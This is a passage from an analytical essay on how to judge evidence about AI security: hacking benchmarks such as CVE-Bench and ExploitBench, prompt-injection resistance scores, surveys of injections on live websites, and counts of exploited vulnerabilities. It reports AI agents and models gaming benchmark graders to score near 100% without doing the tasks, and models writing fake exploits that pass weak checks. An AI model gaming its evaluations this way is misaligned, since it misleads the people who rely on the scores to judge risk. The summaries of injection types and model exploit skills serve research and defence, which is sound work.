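Kang presented CVE-Bench as a way to find out whether such results were representative. Its agents used GPT-4o, which is newer than GPT-4. With descriptions and five attempts, the best of them exploited between 12.5% and 25% of the 40 flaws, depending on which version of the result is right. The 95% interval for the higher figure is about 14% to 40%, well below the earlier study's 62%. The choice of flaws is a likely reason for the drop, but probably not the only one. CVE-Bench stopped each attempt after 30 rounds, whereas in the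 earlier study GPT-4 had averaged more than 30 actions on five of the 15 flaws.

Both results are now history. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was scoring 90% on CVE-Bench without descriptions, according to *CyberEvolver*.

| Model | Flaws tested | Attempts per flaw | Success with descriptions | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2024) | 15 | 5 | 87% | 7% |
| GPT-4o (2025) | 40 | 5 | 12.5% to 25% | 10% to 13% |
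| GPT-5.3-Codex (2026) | 34 | 1 | – | 90% |

The last row is not exactly comparable with the one above it. OpenAI used 34 of the 40 tasks and the benchmark's first version, which still had the faulty graders. The vulnerabilities had also been public for about 20 months, so the model may have encountered them in training. Two other agent systems were reported to score only 30% with five attempts at around the same time. But a rise from about 10% to 90% in eleven months is probably too large for these problems to explain. CVE-Bench's low scores from March 2025 were out of date in less than a year. The 87% was a poor estimate for GPT-4 but a fair indication of what later models could do.

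### Attacking software and resisting attack

CVE-Bench measures how well AI attacks software. Other benchmarks measure how well AI systems resist attack, and a reader who confuses the two can mistake a high attack score for a sign that a system is secure. GPT-6 Astra has scores of both kinds.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%, according to noze's launch article, *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI tested Astra with the access it reserves for approved security work. The score therefore indicates what the model can do with its usual restrictions relaxed, which matters most if criminals get around those restrictions or build something equally capable.

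The security company Gray Swan provides a benchmark that tests resistance to 1,810 prompt injections, which try to make AI agents steal or destroy data, compromise systems or make unauthorised payments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) estimates an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for Sol. If every attempt had the same chance, Astra's figure would mean about 0.6% per attempt. An attacker who can send thousands of emails may still find that worthwhile.

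By these measures, Astra was a more dangerous attacker than Sol and a harder target. A single score for "AI security" would hide one of those facts. OpenAI has a commercial interest in how its product scores, just as Zenity has an interest in showing that such products are unsafe. Gray Swan, an outside company, supplied the attacks and ran the test, which somewhat offsets OpenAI's interest.

### Optimising for the score

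Once a score matters, people work to raise it, and they can do so without improving what it was meant to measure. The simplest way is to train a model on the test. This can happen by accident, since developers train models on text from the internet, which includes published benchmarks.

OpenAI had this worry about Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra's score fell to 39.0% and Sol's to 11.5%, noze reported. Some of the fall may be because the new flaws were harder, so it does not cleanly measure how much the original score was inflated. While working on the new test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which no score would have captured. OpenAI said it was disclosing them to the software's maintainers.

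A developer can also fit a model to a type of attack without training on the test. OpenAI trains its models to resist prompt injections written by an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and also uses GPT-Red in its internal tests. OpenAI reports that on its internal test of instructions hidden in outside material, the share of attacks that Astra resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold. On Gray Swan's attacks, it fell only about threefold. The comparison is rough because the two tests count attempts differently, but this is the pattern to expect if a model has learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks better than attacks in general.

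A whole field can also optimise for a score. Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking pushed AI research towards ever-larger deep learning models because these reliably raised accuracy, the measure that counted. Machine-learning papers once commonly plotted accuracy against the amount of training data a method needed. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced those plots, so a method that learns from little data gets less credit. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of such criticisms, describes how several rival approaches faded after deep learning took off around 2014. The equivalent danger in security is that designers build a defence that blocks the attacks in the benchmark but pay little attention to cost, convenience or attacks that are hard to score.

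Benchmark builders have practical remedies. They can write new tasks, as OpenAI did, or test against an attacker whose work they kept out of training, as OpenAI did for half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks. They can retire tests that the best systems have nearly mastered. They can also keep the test secret and have a neutral referee score it, an arrangement that *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) recommends for the sciences generally. But a referee helps only if people trust it, and the more of a benchmark its builders withhold, the less outsiders can check. Outside checking was one of the main reasons to prefer benchmarks to demonstrations.

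The builders' more ambitious reply is that optimising for the score was always the purpose. DARPA wanted teams to optimise for word accuracy, and speech recognition improved because they did. Statisticians advised keeping test data private, yet machine-learning researchers put it online and tuned their systems against it for years. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". One version of this defence is that an overused test may exaggerate every system's score and still rank them correctly.

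The ExploitBench results fit that defence, though they cover only two models. Both scores fell sharply on the new flaws, but Astra stayed well ahead of Sol. A customer could have used either version to choose the better model, but the versions are not interchangeable for estimating risk, because 100% and 39% lead to very different estimates.

Speech recognition is also an easier case for benchmarks than security. A transcription system tuned to last year's recordings will probably work on this year's, because people don't change how they talk in order to defeat it. But attackers change their methods when a defence starts to work, so a model tuned to last year's attacks may do much worse against the next ones.

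## The case for counting real attacks and their harm

Demonstrations and benchmarks show what attackers could do, but many people who defend large organisations would rather know what attackers actually do, how often they do it and how much damage they cause. Defenders never have time to fix everything, so working on an attack that nobody uses takes time away from stopping those that criminals use every day. On this view, a talk at Black Hat or a high score on CVE-Bench is a reason to watch for an attack, but not yet to treat it as urgent.

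The view comes from ordinary software security, where defenders learned that attackers ignore most known flaws.

### How few flaws attackers use

In 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) applied this lesson in *BOD 22-01*, an order to federal agencies. CISA said attackers had used fewer than 4% of all known vulnerabilities, and it told agencies to fix those first instead of working through thousands of flaws that attackers might never use.

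Later counts range from about 1% to 6%, partly because they measure different things. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* covers 237,687 published CVEs and finds that attackers had tried to exploit about 6% of them, or roughly 14,000. Bettini (2026) reported in February that the security company VulnCheck could confirm attacks on only 1% of 2025's vulnerabilities. Attackers had had little time by then to exploit the newest ones. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck first learned of attacks on 495 flaws, according to Garrity's (2026) *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*. That equals 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in those six months. It doesn't measure the share of new CVEs that attackers will eventually exploit, because some of the 495 were older and attackers may still exploit many of the new ones.

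Attackers ignore most flaws, even after someone publishes a working proof of concept. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* covers 21,667 flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026. About 4,100 of them (19%) already had public or working exploit code. Flashpoint knew of attacks on 239 flaws in the same period.

Some exploited flaws also reach far more organisations than others. Cyentia found that half of all exploited flaws never showed up at more than one in 5,000 organisations, and fewer than 5% reached more than one in ten.

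### From severity scores to forecasts

Before these counts were available, many organisations decided what to fix by severity score, commonly fixing everything that scored 7 or more out of 10. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* points out that this rule can cover more than half of all published vulnerabilities. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue gave agencies a much shorter list, because it includes a flaw only when there is evidence that someone has exploited it.

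However, a flaw joins the KEV only after attackers have found a victim. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is meant to give earlier warning by estimating the chance that attackers will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. Its creators presented the first version at Black Hat in 2019, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*. Cyentia tested a later version by comparing strategies that required the same amount of work. Following EPSS would have covered 93% of the exploitation risk, compared with 37% for fixing flaws with severity scores of 9 or more. Cyentia did the study with FIRST, the industry forum that hosts EPSS, so the test was not fully independent.

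The fifth version of EPSS, released in June 2026, scores more than 318,000 CVEs. One of its inputs is published exploit code, which Empirical Security treats as a possible sign of higher risk. EPSS therefore gives demonstrations some weight as evidence about what attackers will do next.

CISA has also stopped relying so heavily on past attacks. In a new directive, BOD 26-04, CISA (2026) tells agencies to consider whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack would give them. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets at least three of these four criteria, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. So agencies may have to fix a flaw within three days even if nobody has exploited it yet. But CISA found that only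 1% of agencies' flaws needed fixing that quickly, and that more than 60% could wait for the next system update.

### "Real attackers guess"

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning have faced similar criticism. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that real attackers use much simpler methods than those in academic papers. Computing a gradient means working out how each small change to an input would alter a model's output, which helps an attacker find a tiny change that fools the model. Doing this directly requires access to the model's inner workings, which outsiders rarely have.

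The idea for the paper came from a research seminar in July 2022, where people from industry kept telling academics that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In one month, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. Most looked unlike anything in its training data. The team examined a small subset of the rest and found decades-old tricks.

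Apruzzese and colleagues explain this by arguing that an attacker will choose the working method that takes the least money and time. Academic papers tend to measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries sent to a model, which leaves out time. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. But the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted theirs last, so a criminal in a hurry might have preferred the third-placed team's approach. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from four leading security conferences. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none included the cost of people's time.

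They also objected to testing models in isolation. Facebook's spam filter, for example, combined machine learning with other techniques in several layers, and a spammer had to get past all of them. This objection supports the people who demonstrate attacks on whole products.

The title overstates the evidence. In their conference talk, the authors wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" on a slide about whether real attackers compute gradients. The phishing data came from one company's detector in one month, and a page built with gradients might look much like any other evasive page.

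Later papers have mostly repeated the claim without testing it again. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting intruders in computer networks, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the statement that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. The broader complaint about academic priorities has more support. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, reviewed the literature and reported that most research on attacks concerned fooling a finished model. Practitioners were more worried about attackers who corrupt training data or steal models.

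Lists of "real-world" attacks on AI also need careful reading. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines cases mainly from a public list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. One problem it identifies is that academics carried out some of the attacks without malice, so it is unclear whether anyone else would want to.

None of this gives much reason to dismiss AgentFlayer. Zenity's attacks relied on written instructions instead of gradients, so they are the kind of low-effort attack that Apruzzese and colleagues expect criminals to use. This leaves open whether criminals have started using them.

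### Prompt injection on live websites

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from October 2025 in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They checked the matches and found that more than half were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles about the subject. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Those pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the sample, or about one in 87,000.

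Further examples from two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. The researchers sorted the injections by apparent purpose, and some had more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
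| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI program | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Only 13 of the injections tried to steal data, which was the aim of Zenity's best-known demonstration. The websites' own operators wrote 78% of the injections, and many seem to have been trying to keep AI companies from collecting their pages. In those cases, it is debatable whether the operator or the AI company is the attacker.

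Most of the injections were also ineffective. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the hidden instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. Commercial models such as GPT followed the instruction in 5 of 800 runs. These rates slightly understate the models' vulnerability, since some injections failed only because the page was too long to process. The test also covered only summaries, so it provides little evidence about agents that can send emails or spend money.

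Google reached similar conclusions in April 2026 after scanning several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each containing two to three billion pages. It mostly found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and instructions meant to guide AI summaries or keep AI programs away. A few injections tried to steal data or delete files, but they were crude. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. This is the most direct evidence on whether criminals copy conference demonstrations, and it suggests they had not yet done so at scale on the public web.

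Google also found that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace they would triple within a year. But Google did not publish how many injections it counted, and three months is a short time to project a trend from.

Neither study could measure losses, because both counted text on web pages rather than victims. Neither covered emails, private documents or most social media. Zenity's attack on ChatGPT arrived in a file, so if criminals had copied it exactly, their attacks would not have appeared in either study's counts.

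Firmer evidence shows that criminals attack AI products through ordinary flaws in the software around the model. Garrity found that 28 of the 495 flaws attackers had newly exploited were in AI products. VulnCheck, which runs real vulnerable machines as bait, saw attacks on ten of the 28. Attackers who broke into LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, stole login details, probably for services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and installed software that mines cryptocurrency. As Apruzzese and colleagues would predict, these attackers took logins and computing power, which criminals valued long before AI assistants existed.

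### Late and missing records

The main objection to counting attacks is that the counts come too late and miss too much, especially for a new technology. Evidence arrives slowly even for ordinary software. Cyentia found that half of the flaws attackers eventually exploit are first attacked more than 139 days after publication.

This delay weakens one of Garrity's own conclusions. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, uses AI to find software flaws. Garrity reported that it had produced more than 23,000 findings and 126 published CVEs. Attackers had exploited only one of those CVEs, and Garrity concluded that the danger had been "overhyped". But the project was less than three months old at the end of June, so most of the flaws it found had probably not been public long enough to know whether attackers would exploit them.

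Catalogues also miss many attacks. For the first half of 2026, CISA listed 82 exploited flaws, Flashpoint listed 239 and VulnCheck listed 495. Flashpoint and VulnCheck sell this kind of information, so they benefit if the free government list looks incomplete. But VulnCheck saw attackers exploit 61 of its 495 flaws on its bait machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. Other flaws are missing from the CVE list itself. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 that were public under a reserved CVE number but had no entry. A prompt injection that works because a model treats untrusted text as instructions may never get a CVE number, and KEV and EPSS cannot cover a flaw without one.

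Attacks on real victims may leave even fewer records than software flaws do. Someone whose assistant quietly sends a file to a stranger may never find out, and a company that does find out may prefer not to tell anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that each successful attack has a 5% chance of reaching a public record. Fourteen attacks would then leave no record about half the time (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49), and 58 attacks would leave none about 5% of the time. An empty database is therefore weak evidence of safety unless someone knows how likely it was to record an attack.

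Counts of past attacks may also be a poor guide to future ones because the targets are changing. Google attributes the scarcity of serious prompt injection partly to the fact that AI systems, even when compromised, often could not carry out harmful actions reliably. Newer systems are more capable and therefore more worth attacking, while AI tools make the attacks cheaper. Google expects attempts to become more frequent and more sophisticated.

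People who favour counting can answer some of these objections. They don't have to wait for victims to report attacks, because bait machines and web archives record attempts directly. They can also allow for the delay by comparing flaws of the same age. Garrity did this and found that attackers exploited roughly 200 CVEs within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as in earlier periods, although the number of new CVEs had grown sharply. Defenders also need some reason to postpone work on a problem. If the lack of real attacks so far never counts as a reason, they have to keep treating every demonstrated attack as urgent.

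This reply is convincing for ordinary software, where forecasters can learn from thousands of exploited flaws, but less so for AI assistants, which have been able to act on people's behalf for only a few years. The studies of live websites are good evidence that criminals were not using prompt injection to steal data on a large scale through public web pages in early 2026. They are poor evidence about targeted email attacks and even weaker evidence about attacks in 2027.

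Counting real attacks also misses the ones that were prevented. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT flaw before Zenity described it on stage. If nobody ever exploited the flaw, the demonstration may be part of the reason, but a count of attacks can't distinguish that flaw from one that no criminal wanted to exploit.

### What the counts leave out

Although damage is central to this view, the catalogues barely measure it. KEV records that someone exploited a flaw, whether the attack slowed down a computer or stole a million medical records. EPSS forecasts whether an attack will happen but doesn't estimate how much harm it would do.

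Small harms spread across many people are also hard to count. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,040 injections that promoted content or products and 48 that promoted job candidates. If one of them works, a shopper gets slightly worse advice or another applicant loses an interview, and neither has any reason to suspect an attack. Harm from jailbreaks is hard to count too, because the user who gets dangerous help from a model won't report it, and the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

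Rare disasters are the hardest case. An attack with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a billion dollars of damage costs a million dollars a year on average, twice as much as a hundred $5,000 frauds a year. The frauds would appear in the records within weeks, but there is a 90% chance that a century of records would contain no such attack (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90).

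## Can anyone else repeat the result?

Records of real attacks are incomplete, so anyone judging the security of AI systems still has to rely on demonstrations and benchmarks. This is why it matters whether people other than the original researchers can check them.

Outsiders can check whether they can rerun a test, whether they get the same outcome, and whether that outcome supports the researchers' claim. A result can pass some of these checks and fail others. For example, if a benchmark's grader marks every attack as successful, including the ones that failed, every rerun will give the same incorrect score of 100%. Demonstrations are hard to check mainly because outsiders often can't run the attack. Researchers build benchmarks to be rerun, and the most serious errors in them concern what the score means.

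### Why a demonstration is hard to repeat

The audience for Zenity's AgentFlayer talk couldn't repeat the ChatGPT attack, because OpenAI had already fixed the flaw. A researcher who doubts a claim about ordinary software can often install the old version and try the attack on that. But ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's computers, so outsiders can't restore an old version. Vendors also change hosted models for reasons unrelated to security. When an attempt to repeat an attack fails, outsiders usually can't tell whether the vendor fixed the flaw, an unrelated update closed it by accident, or the original claim was wrong.

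A failure to repeat an attack may also be due to chance, because a model can respond differently to the same text. If an attack works 20% of the time, someone who tries it five times has a 33% chance of seeing only failures (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). It would take 14 failures in a row to cast serious doubt on the claimed rate, because a run that long would happen less than 5% of the time if the rate were correct. Outsiders can do this calculation only if the demonstrator gives a success rate.

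Researchers also withhold details for safety, as Fang and colleagues did with the prompt behind their 87% result. The 2026 dispute over a demonstration against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also involved private evidence. David Brumley, who helped create ExploitBench, the benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks, released its test environments publicly. But Brumley (2026) explains in *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* that the team withheld its transcripts of Anthropic's Mythos model because it had signed a confidentiality agreement and the transcripts contained unpublished working attacks.

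The vendor is often the only outsider who repeats a demonstration. If it fixes the flaw and pays a bounty, it has in effect confirmed the flaw, as in the ChatGPT case. A denial is harder to interpret, because the company has an interest in playing the flaw down and rarely publishes what it tried. Open-source projects are easier to follow, since their developers discuss many flaws on public mailing lists. In 2025, a discussion on one of those lists exposed serious problems with a DEF CON talk.

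### A DEF CON talk about Linux

On 10 August 2025, a speaker at DEF CON gave a 45-minute talk called *Jailbreaking the Hivemind*. It was about flaws in eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. The talk was not about attacking AI, though its title might suggest that.

Three weeks earlier, the speaker had emailed Linux developers to report 11 flaws in eBPF. He or she claimed that proof-of-concept exploits had succeeded between 52% and 95% of the time and promised a complete set, but only summaries reached the private mailing list for organisations that distribute Linux. That list allows at most 14 days of secrecy, so on 3 August Alexander Peslyak, a Linux security expert who writes as Solar Designer, made the summaries public. Default settings should keep ordinary users from reaching the flaws at all, as Solar Designer (2025) noted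 in *Linux kernel*, so even if the flaws were real, they would have threatened few systems.

The distributors couldn't test the claimed success rates because they had no code to run. With the code, they could easily have checked the rates in an afternoon, since an exploit that works 52% of the time fails five times in a row only about 2.5% of the time (0.48⁵ ≈ 0.025).

In late September, Solar Designer asked on the public list whether anyone had fixed the flaws. Willy Tarreau (2025), a Linux developer who had passed the report to the eBPF maintainers, replied that they considered none of the 11 to be security issues and had fixed nothing. Solar Designer reread the original email and noticed signs that an AI had written parts of it. For example, a flaw with a severity score of 7.5 appeared under a heading for scores of 8.5 and above, although other parts were suspiciously precise. The speaker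 had promised to release the research tools by the end of August, but the public repository contained a description and a licence and no working code.

Solar Designer thought the research had probably never existed or had come from an AI. The speaker might have been trolling the conference, or might have had no results and made something up in time for the talk. The Stack (2025), a technology news site, tried several times to reach the speaker but got no response. A source at DEF CON told the site that the speaker had committed to releasing code that matched the talk.

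The review board had little chance of catching the problem. Conferences often accept talks before the slides exist, and an industry source told The Stack that reviewers don't examine the research deeply at that stage. The finished slides wouldn't have helped much either, since Solar Designer thought they looked "sane".

Public checking worked because the eBPF maintainers knew the code well enough to judge the claims, and because Solar Designer followed up where anyone could read the answer. But it was slow. Tarreau's reply came 45 days after the talk. The Stack also had to remove an incorrect technical remark by one of the experts who criticised the talk. A similar claim about a commercial AI product might have lasted longer, because outsiders can't read the product's code and the vendor has no public mailing list where it must answer.

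One bad talk doesn't show how many others are unsound. Vulnerability reports are easier to count, but estimates of how many are unsound vary widely. Solar Designer told The Stack that two or three of the 59 reports the distributors' list had received that year were time-wasting ones produced by AI. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the Curl project, said about 20% of submissions to its bug bounty were low-quality AI reports. The bounty's payments may explain much of the difference.

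### Reruns that repeat the mistake

Benchmarks avoid most of these obstacles, but rerunning one only reduces random error. Suppose an AI agent completes 20% of its tasks, and the grader also passes 10% of its failures. The reported score will be about 28% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1). Running the test a thousand times would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be eight points too high.

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, showed how large such errors could be. The researchers wrote an agent that tried to get high scores on eight well-known benchmarks without doing any of the tasks. According to Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, it scored about 100% on six, 98% on GAIA (a test of general assistants) and 73% on OSWorld (a test of using desktop software).

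The team then automated the work. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a tool that directs an AI coding agent to study a benchmark, look for weaknesses in its grading and build an exploit. The exploit had to go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model during a real test. BenchJack's exploits scored above 90% on nine of ten benchmarks, this time including OSWorld. On SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of fixing real software bugs, a nine-line file was enough to pass nearly every task.

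The most damaging flaws were of two kinds. Some benchmarks ran the agent and the grader in the same environment, so the agent could interfere with the grading. Others trusted output that the agent could alter. Either kind usually affected every task in a benchmark, while many of the other flaws affected only one. BenchJack listed 219 flaws, but that count depends partly on an AI tool's judgment about what to call a flaw. The exploits are stronger evidence because anyone can run them and check the score.

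The ten benchmarks test programming, web browsing and other general work, not hacking skill or resistance to attack. They matter here because benchmarks of AI hacking, such as CVE-Bench, also give agents a computer environment and grade the outcome automatically.

The Berkeley audit was itself a demonstration that an agent could get a near-perfect score without doing the work. It did not show that published scores came about this way, although some did, at least in part. Wang and colleagues cite the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose makers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. It had found about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fixes from each project's history. They also cite METR, which tests AI models and saw two models from 2025 exploit the scoring in more than 30% of runs.

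Graders can also be too strict. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a post on Daniel Kang's newsletter, describes a benchmark that marked correct actions as wrong because a website had changed after the grader was written. A separate audit of 168 benchmarks, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), used an AI tool to find critical problems in more than a quarter of the tasks. When the auditors removed the faulty tasks from SWE-bench Verified, average performance rose by 9.9% and the ranking of the models changed. This weakens the argument that a flawed benchmark can still rank systems correctly even if every score is wrong.

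### Exploits that passed the test and failed inspection

Errors of this kind also affect research on AI hacking, where models are often asked to write a proof of concept for a known flaw. *I Can't Believe It's Not a Valid Exploit* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 20 real flaws in Java software, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download. Each model had up to ten tries per run and received feedback after each failure.

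In the simpler version of the experiment, an exploit passed if it ran without crashing and printed a success message. In the other version, the models also received a suggested path through the program to the flaw, and the exploit had to reach the end of that path. An AI chose the paths, and some were wrong.

The team then ran a stricter check, recording which parts of the program each successful exploit had used and comparing them with the known location of the flaw. Across both versions, 116 of 338 runs produced an exploit that passed the first check. Only 65 of those exploits reached the flaw, so 44% of the apparent successes were false. Those 65 exploits covered 12 of the 20 flaws.

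People then inspected the failures and found that some programs reported success whatever happened. Others contained an imitation of the vulnerable software and attacked that instead, or used a normal feature as intended and labelled the result an attack. In several cases, an earlier AI-written description of the flaw had misled the model.

The errors also affected the comparison between models. The simpler version of the experiment gave these results for the 20 flaws:

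| Model | Passed the automatic check | Also reached the real flaw |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 9 |

The smallest model came first on the automatic check and last on the stricter one. With only 20 flaws, the one-point differences mean little, but gpt-oss-20b's fall from 18 to 5 is hard to explain by chance. A customer relying on the automatic scores would have thought the three models were about equal.

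The study is better known for a higher figure. The February 2026 version of the paper reports that human inspection found 71.5% of exploits invalid. Its abstract describes an inspection of both successful and failed exploits, but its discussion applies the figure only to the successful ones. A revised version, which appeared on a workshop programme in June as *PoC-Gym*, describes a narrower inspection. People looked only at exploits that had passed the automatic check but failed the stricter one, to explain why they failed. The revised results and conclusion don't include the 71.5%, so the 44% is safer to quote.

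The 44% is approximate. An exploit can reach the vulnerable code without doing any harm there, so the true share of false successes may be higher. The models also date from 2025. Newer ones may write better exploits, but they might also be better at satisfying a weak check.

### What conferences require

After the eBPF talk, Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode told The Stack that conferences should require "runnable artifacts and independent repro steps". An artefact is the code, data or other material behind a result. Such a rule would probably have exposed the eBPF talk before it reached the stage. But all 116 exploits that passed Gezgin and colleagues' first check were runnable, and 51 of them were false, so someone who understands the flaw still has to check what the code does.

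Public collections of exploit code have the same problem. VulnCheck has people review exploits that strangers post on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the reviewers accepted about 45% of new ones in 2026, down from about 51% in the previous couple of years. The most common reason for rejection was that the repository contained no exploit, and the next was fake code written by AI. Peterson, whose employer sells checked data, warns that many commercial security products count such repositories as signs of risk without checking them. Checking is also risky, because some of the supposed exploits attack whoever runs them. In one case, someone published a copy of VulnCheck's scanner with malicious code added.

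Academic conferences have gone furthest towards Wysopal's rule. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2025) requires authors to make their artefacts available to reviewers when they submit a paper to the 2026 USENIX Security conference. Papers are accepted only if authors make those artefacts public. USENIX also invites papers that try to replicate earlier work. However, authors decide whether anyone tests that their artefacts work and reproduce the results. They may also withhold material that attackers could use before defences are in place, if they explain why. That exception is sensible, but it applies most often to new attacks on real products, which outsiders most need to check.

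Hacker conferences ask for much less. For its December 2026 European event, Black Hat requires speakers to supply a video so that the board can judge how they present, but a white paper or other supporting material is optional, and Black Hat doesn't ask for runnable code on the submission form. It also bans proposals containing text generated by a language model. This might discourage some invented research, but a person can write a false claim without AI. ThinkstScapes (2025), a quarterly review of security research, expects the problem to grow as boards struggle to judge work from short, generic abstracts.

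DEF CON has long said that speakers should back their claims with "factual demonstrations, proofs, and explanations". The eBPF talk showed that stating this norm doesn't ensure speakers follow it. In a small sign of change, AI Village's *Call for Posters* (2026) invited reproductions and negative results for that August's DEF CON, describing posters as right for work that "doesn't fit a talk slot but deserves a hallway audience". This gives people who repeat someone else's attack a place to show it, though a less prominent one than the original speaker had.

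Conferences could ask for more evidence without publishing dangerous code. USENIX's reviewers already see artefacts before the public does, and a hacker conference could ask one trusted outsider to run an attack in private and report how many attempts succeeded. The speaker would have to finish the work earlier, and the conference would have to find an expert for each talk. With a hosted product, the outsider would also have to run the attack before the vendor fixed the flaw.

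### What benchmark builders have changed

Many benchmark builders now package each task with the exact software it needs, which makes it much easier for another team to recreate the conditions and rerun the test. *ExploitGym*, which tests whether AI agents can turn software flaws into working attacks, packages 898 tasks this way.

Benchmark builders have been slower to check their graders. Wang and colleagues published a list of 30 questions for builders to answer before releasing a benchmark, and Kang's newsletter describes an earlier checklist with a public register of the benchmarks its creators have assessed. Yet the Berkeley team tested ten popular benchmarks in 2026 and found serious faults in all of them. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it examined, and the company stopped using the benchmark, according to Buntz.

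Repairs can work if the original design was sound. Wang and colleagues had an AI agent patch the benchmarks and then ran BenchJack again. The patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack soon found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half in only four benchmarks. After three rounds of patching, fewer than 10% of the tasks in those four were still exploitable, and none were in OSWorld and the web-browsing test WebArena. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after their patches. The researchers concluded that some weaknesses were "design choices to be undone", which means rebuilding the benchmark.

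People also need to know which version of a test produced a score. Brumley said in a talk that GPT-5.5 had taken full control of the target in 68% of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, or about 28. Brumley's earlier article, from May 2026, gave the number as two. Readers can't resolve the difference from the public leaderboard, because it mixes runs with different budgets and set-ups. Corrected versions of tests also take time to replace old ones, as OpenAI's use of the first version of CVE-Bench showed.

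Human checking remains the most reliable remedy, but it is also the hardest to expand. *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (2025) still relied on experts to decide whether an attack had worked, and describes reliable automatic checking as an unsolved problem. VulnCheck's staff had reviewed more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026, which shows that people can do this work in bulk. But VulnCheck sells the results, whereas academic benchmark builders usually give theirs away. It would be cheaper to have people check a random sample of passes and failures, then publish the grader's error rate next to the score. If reviewers found ten false passes in a sample of 100, readers would know that roughly a tenth of the reported successes were probably not real.

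## Do the results hold against attackers who adapt?

Even with an accurate grader, a benchmark can make a defence look much stronger than it is, because its attacks stay the same. Developers can adjust a defence until it stops those attacks, but real attackers who fail will study the defence and try something else.

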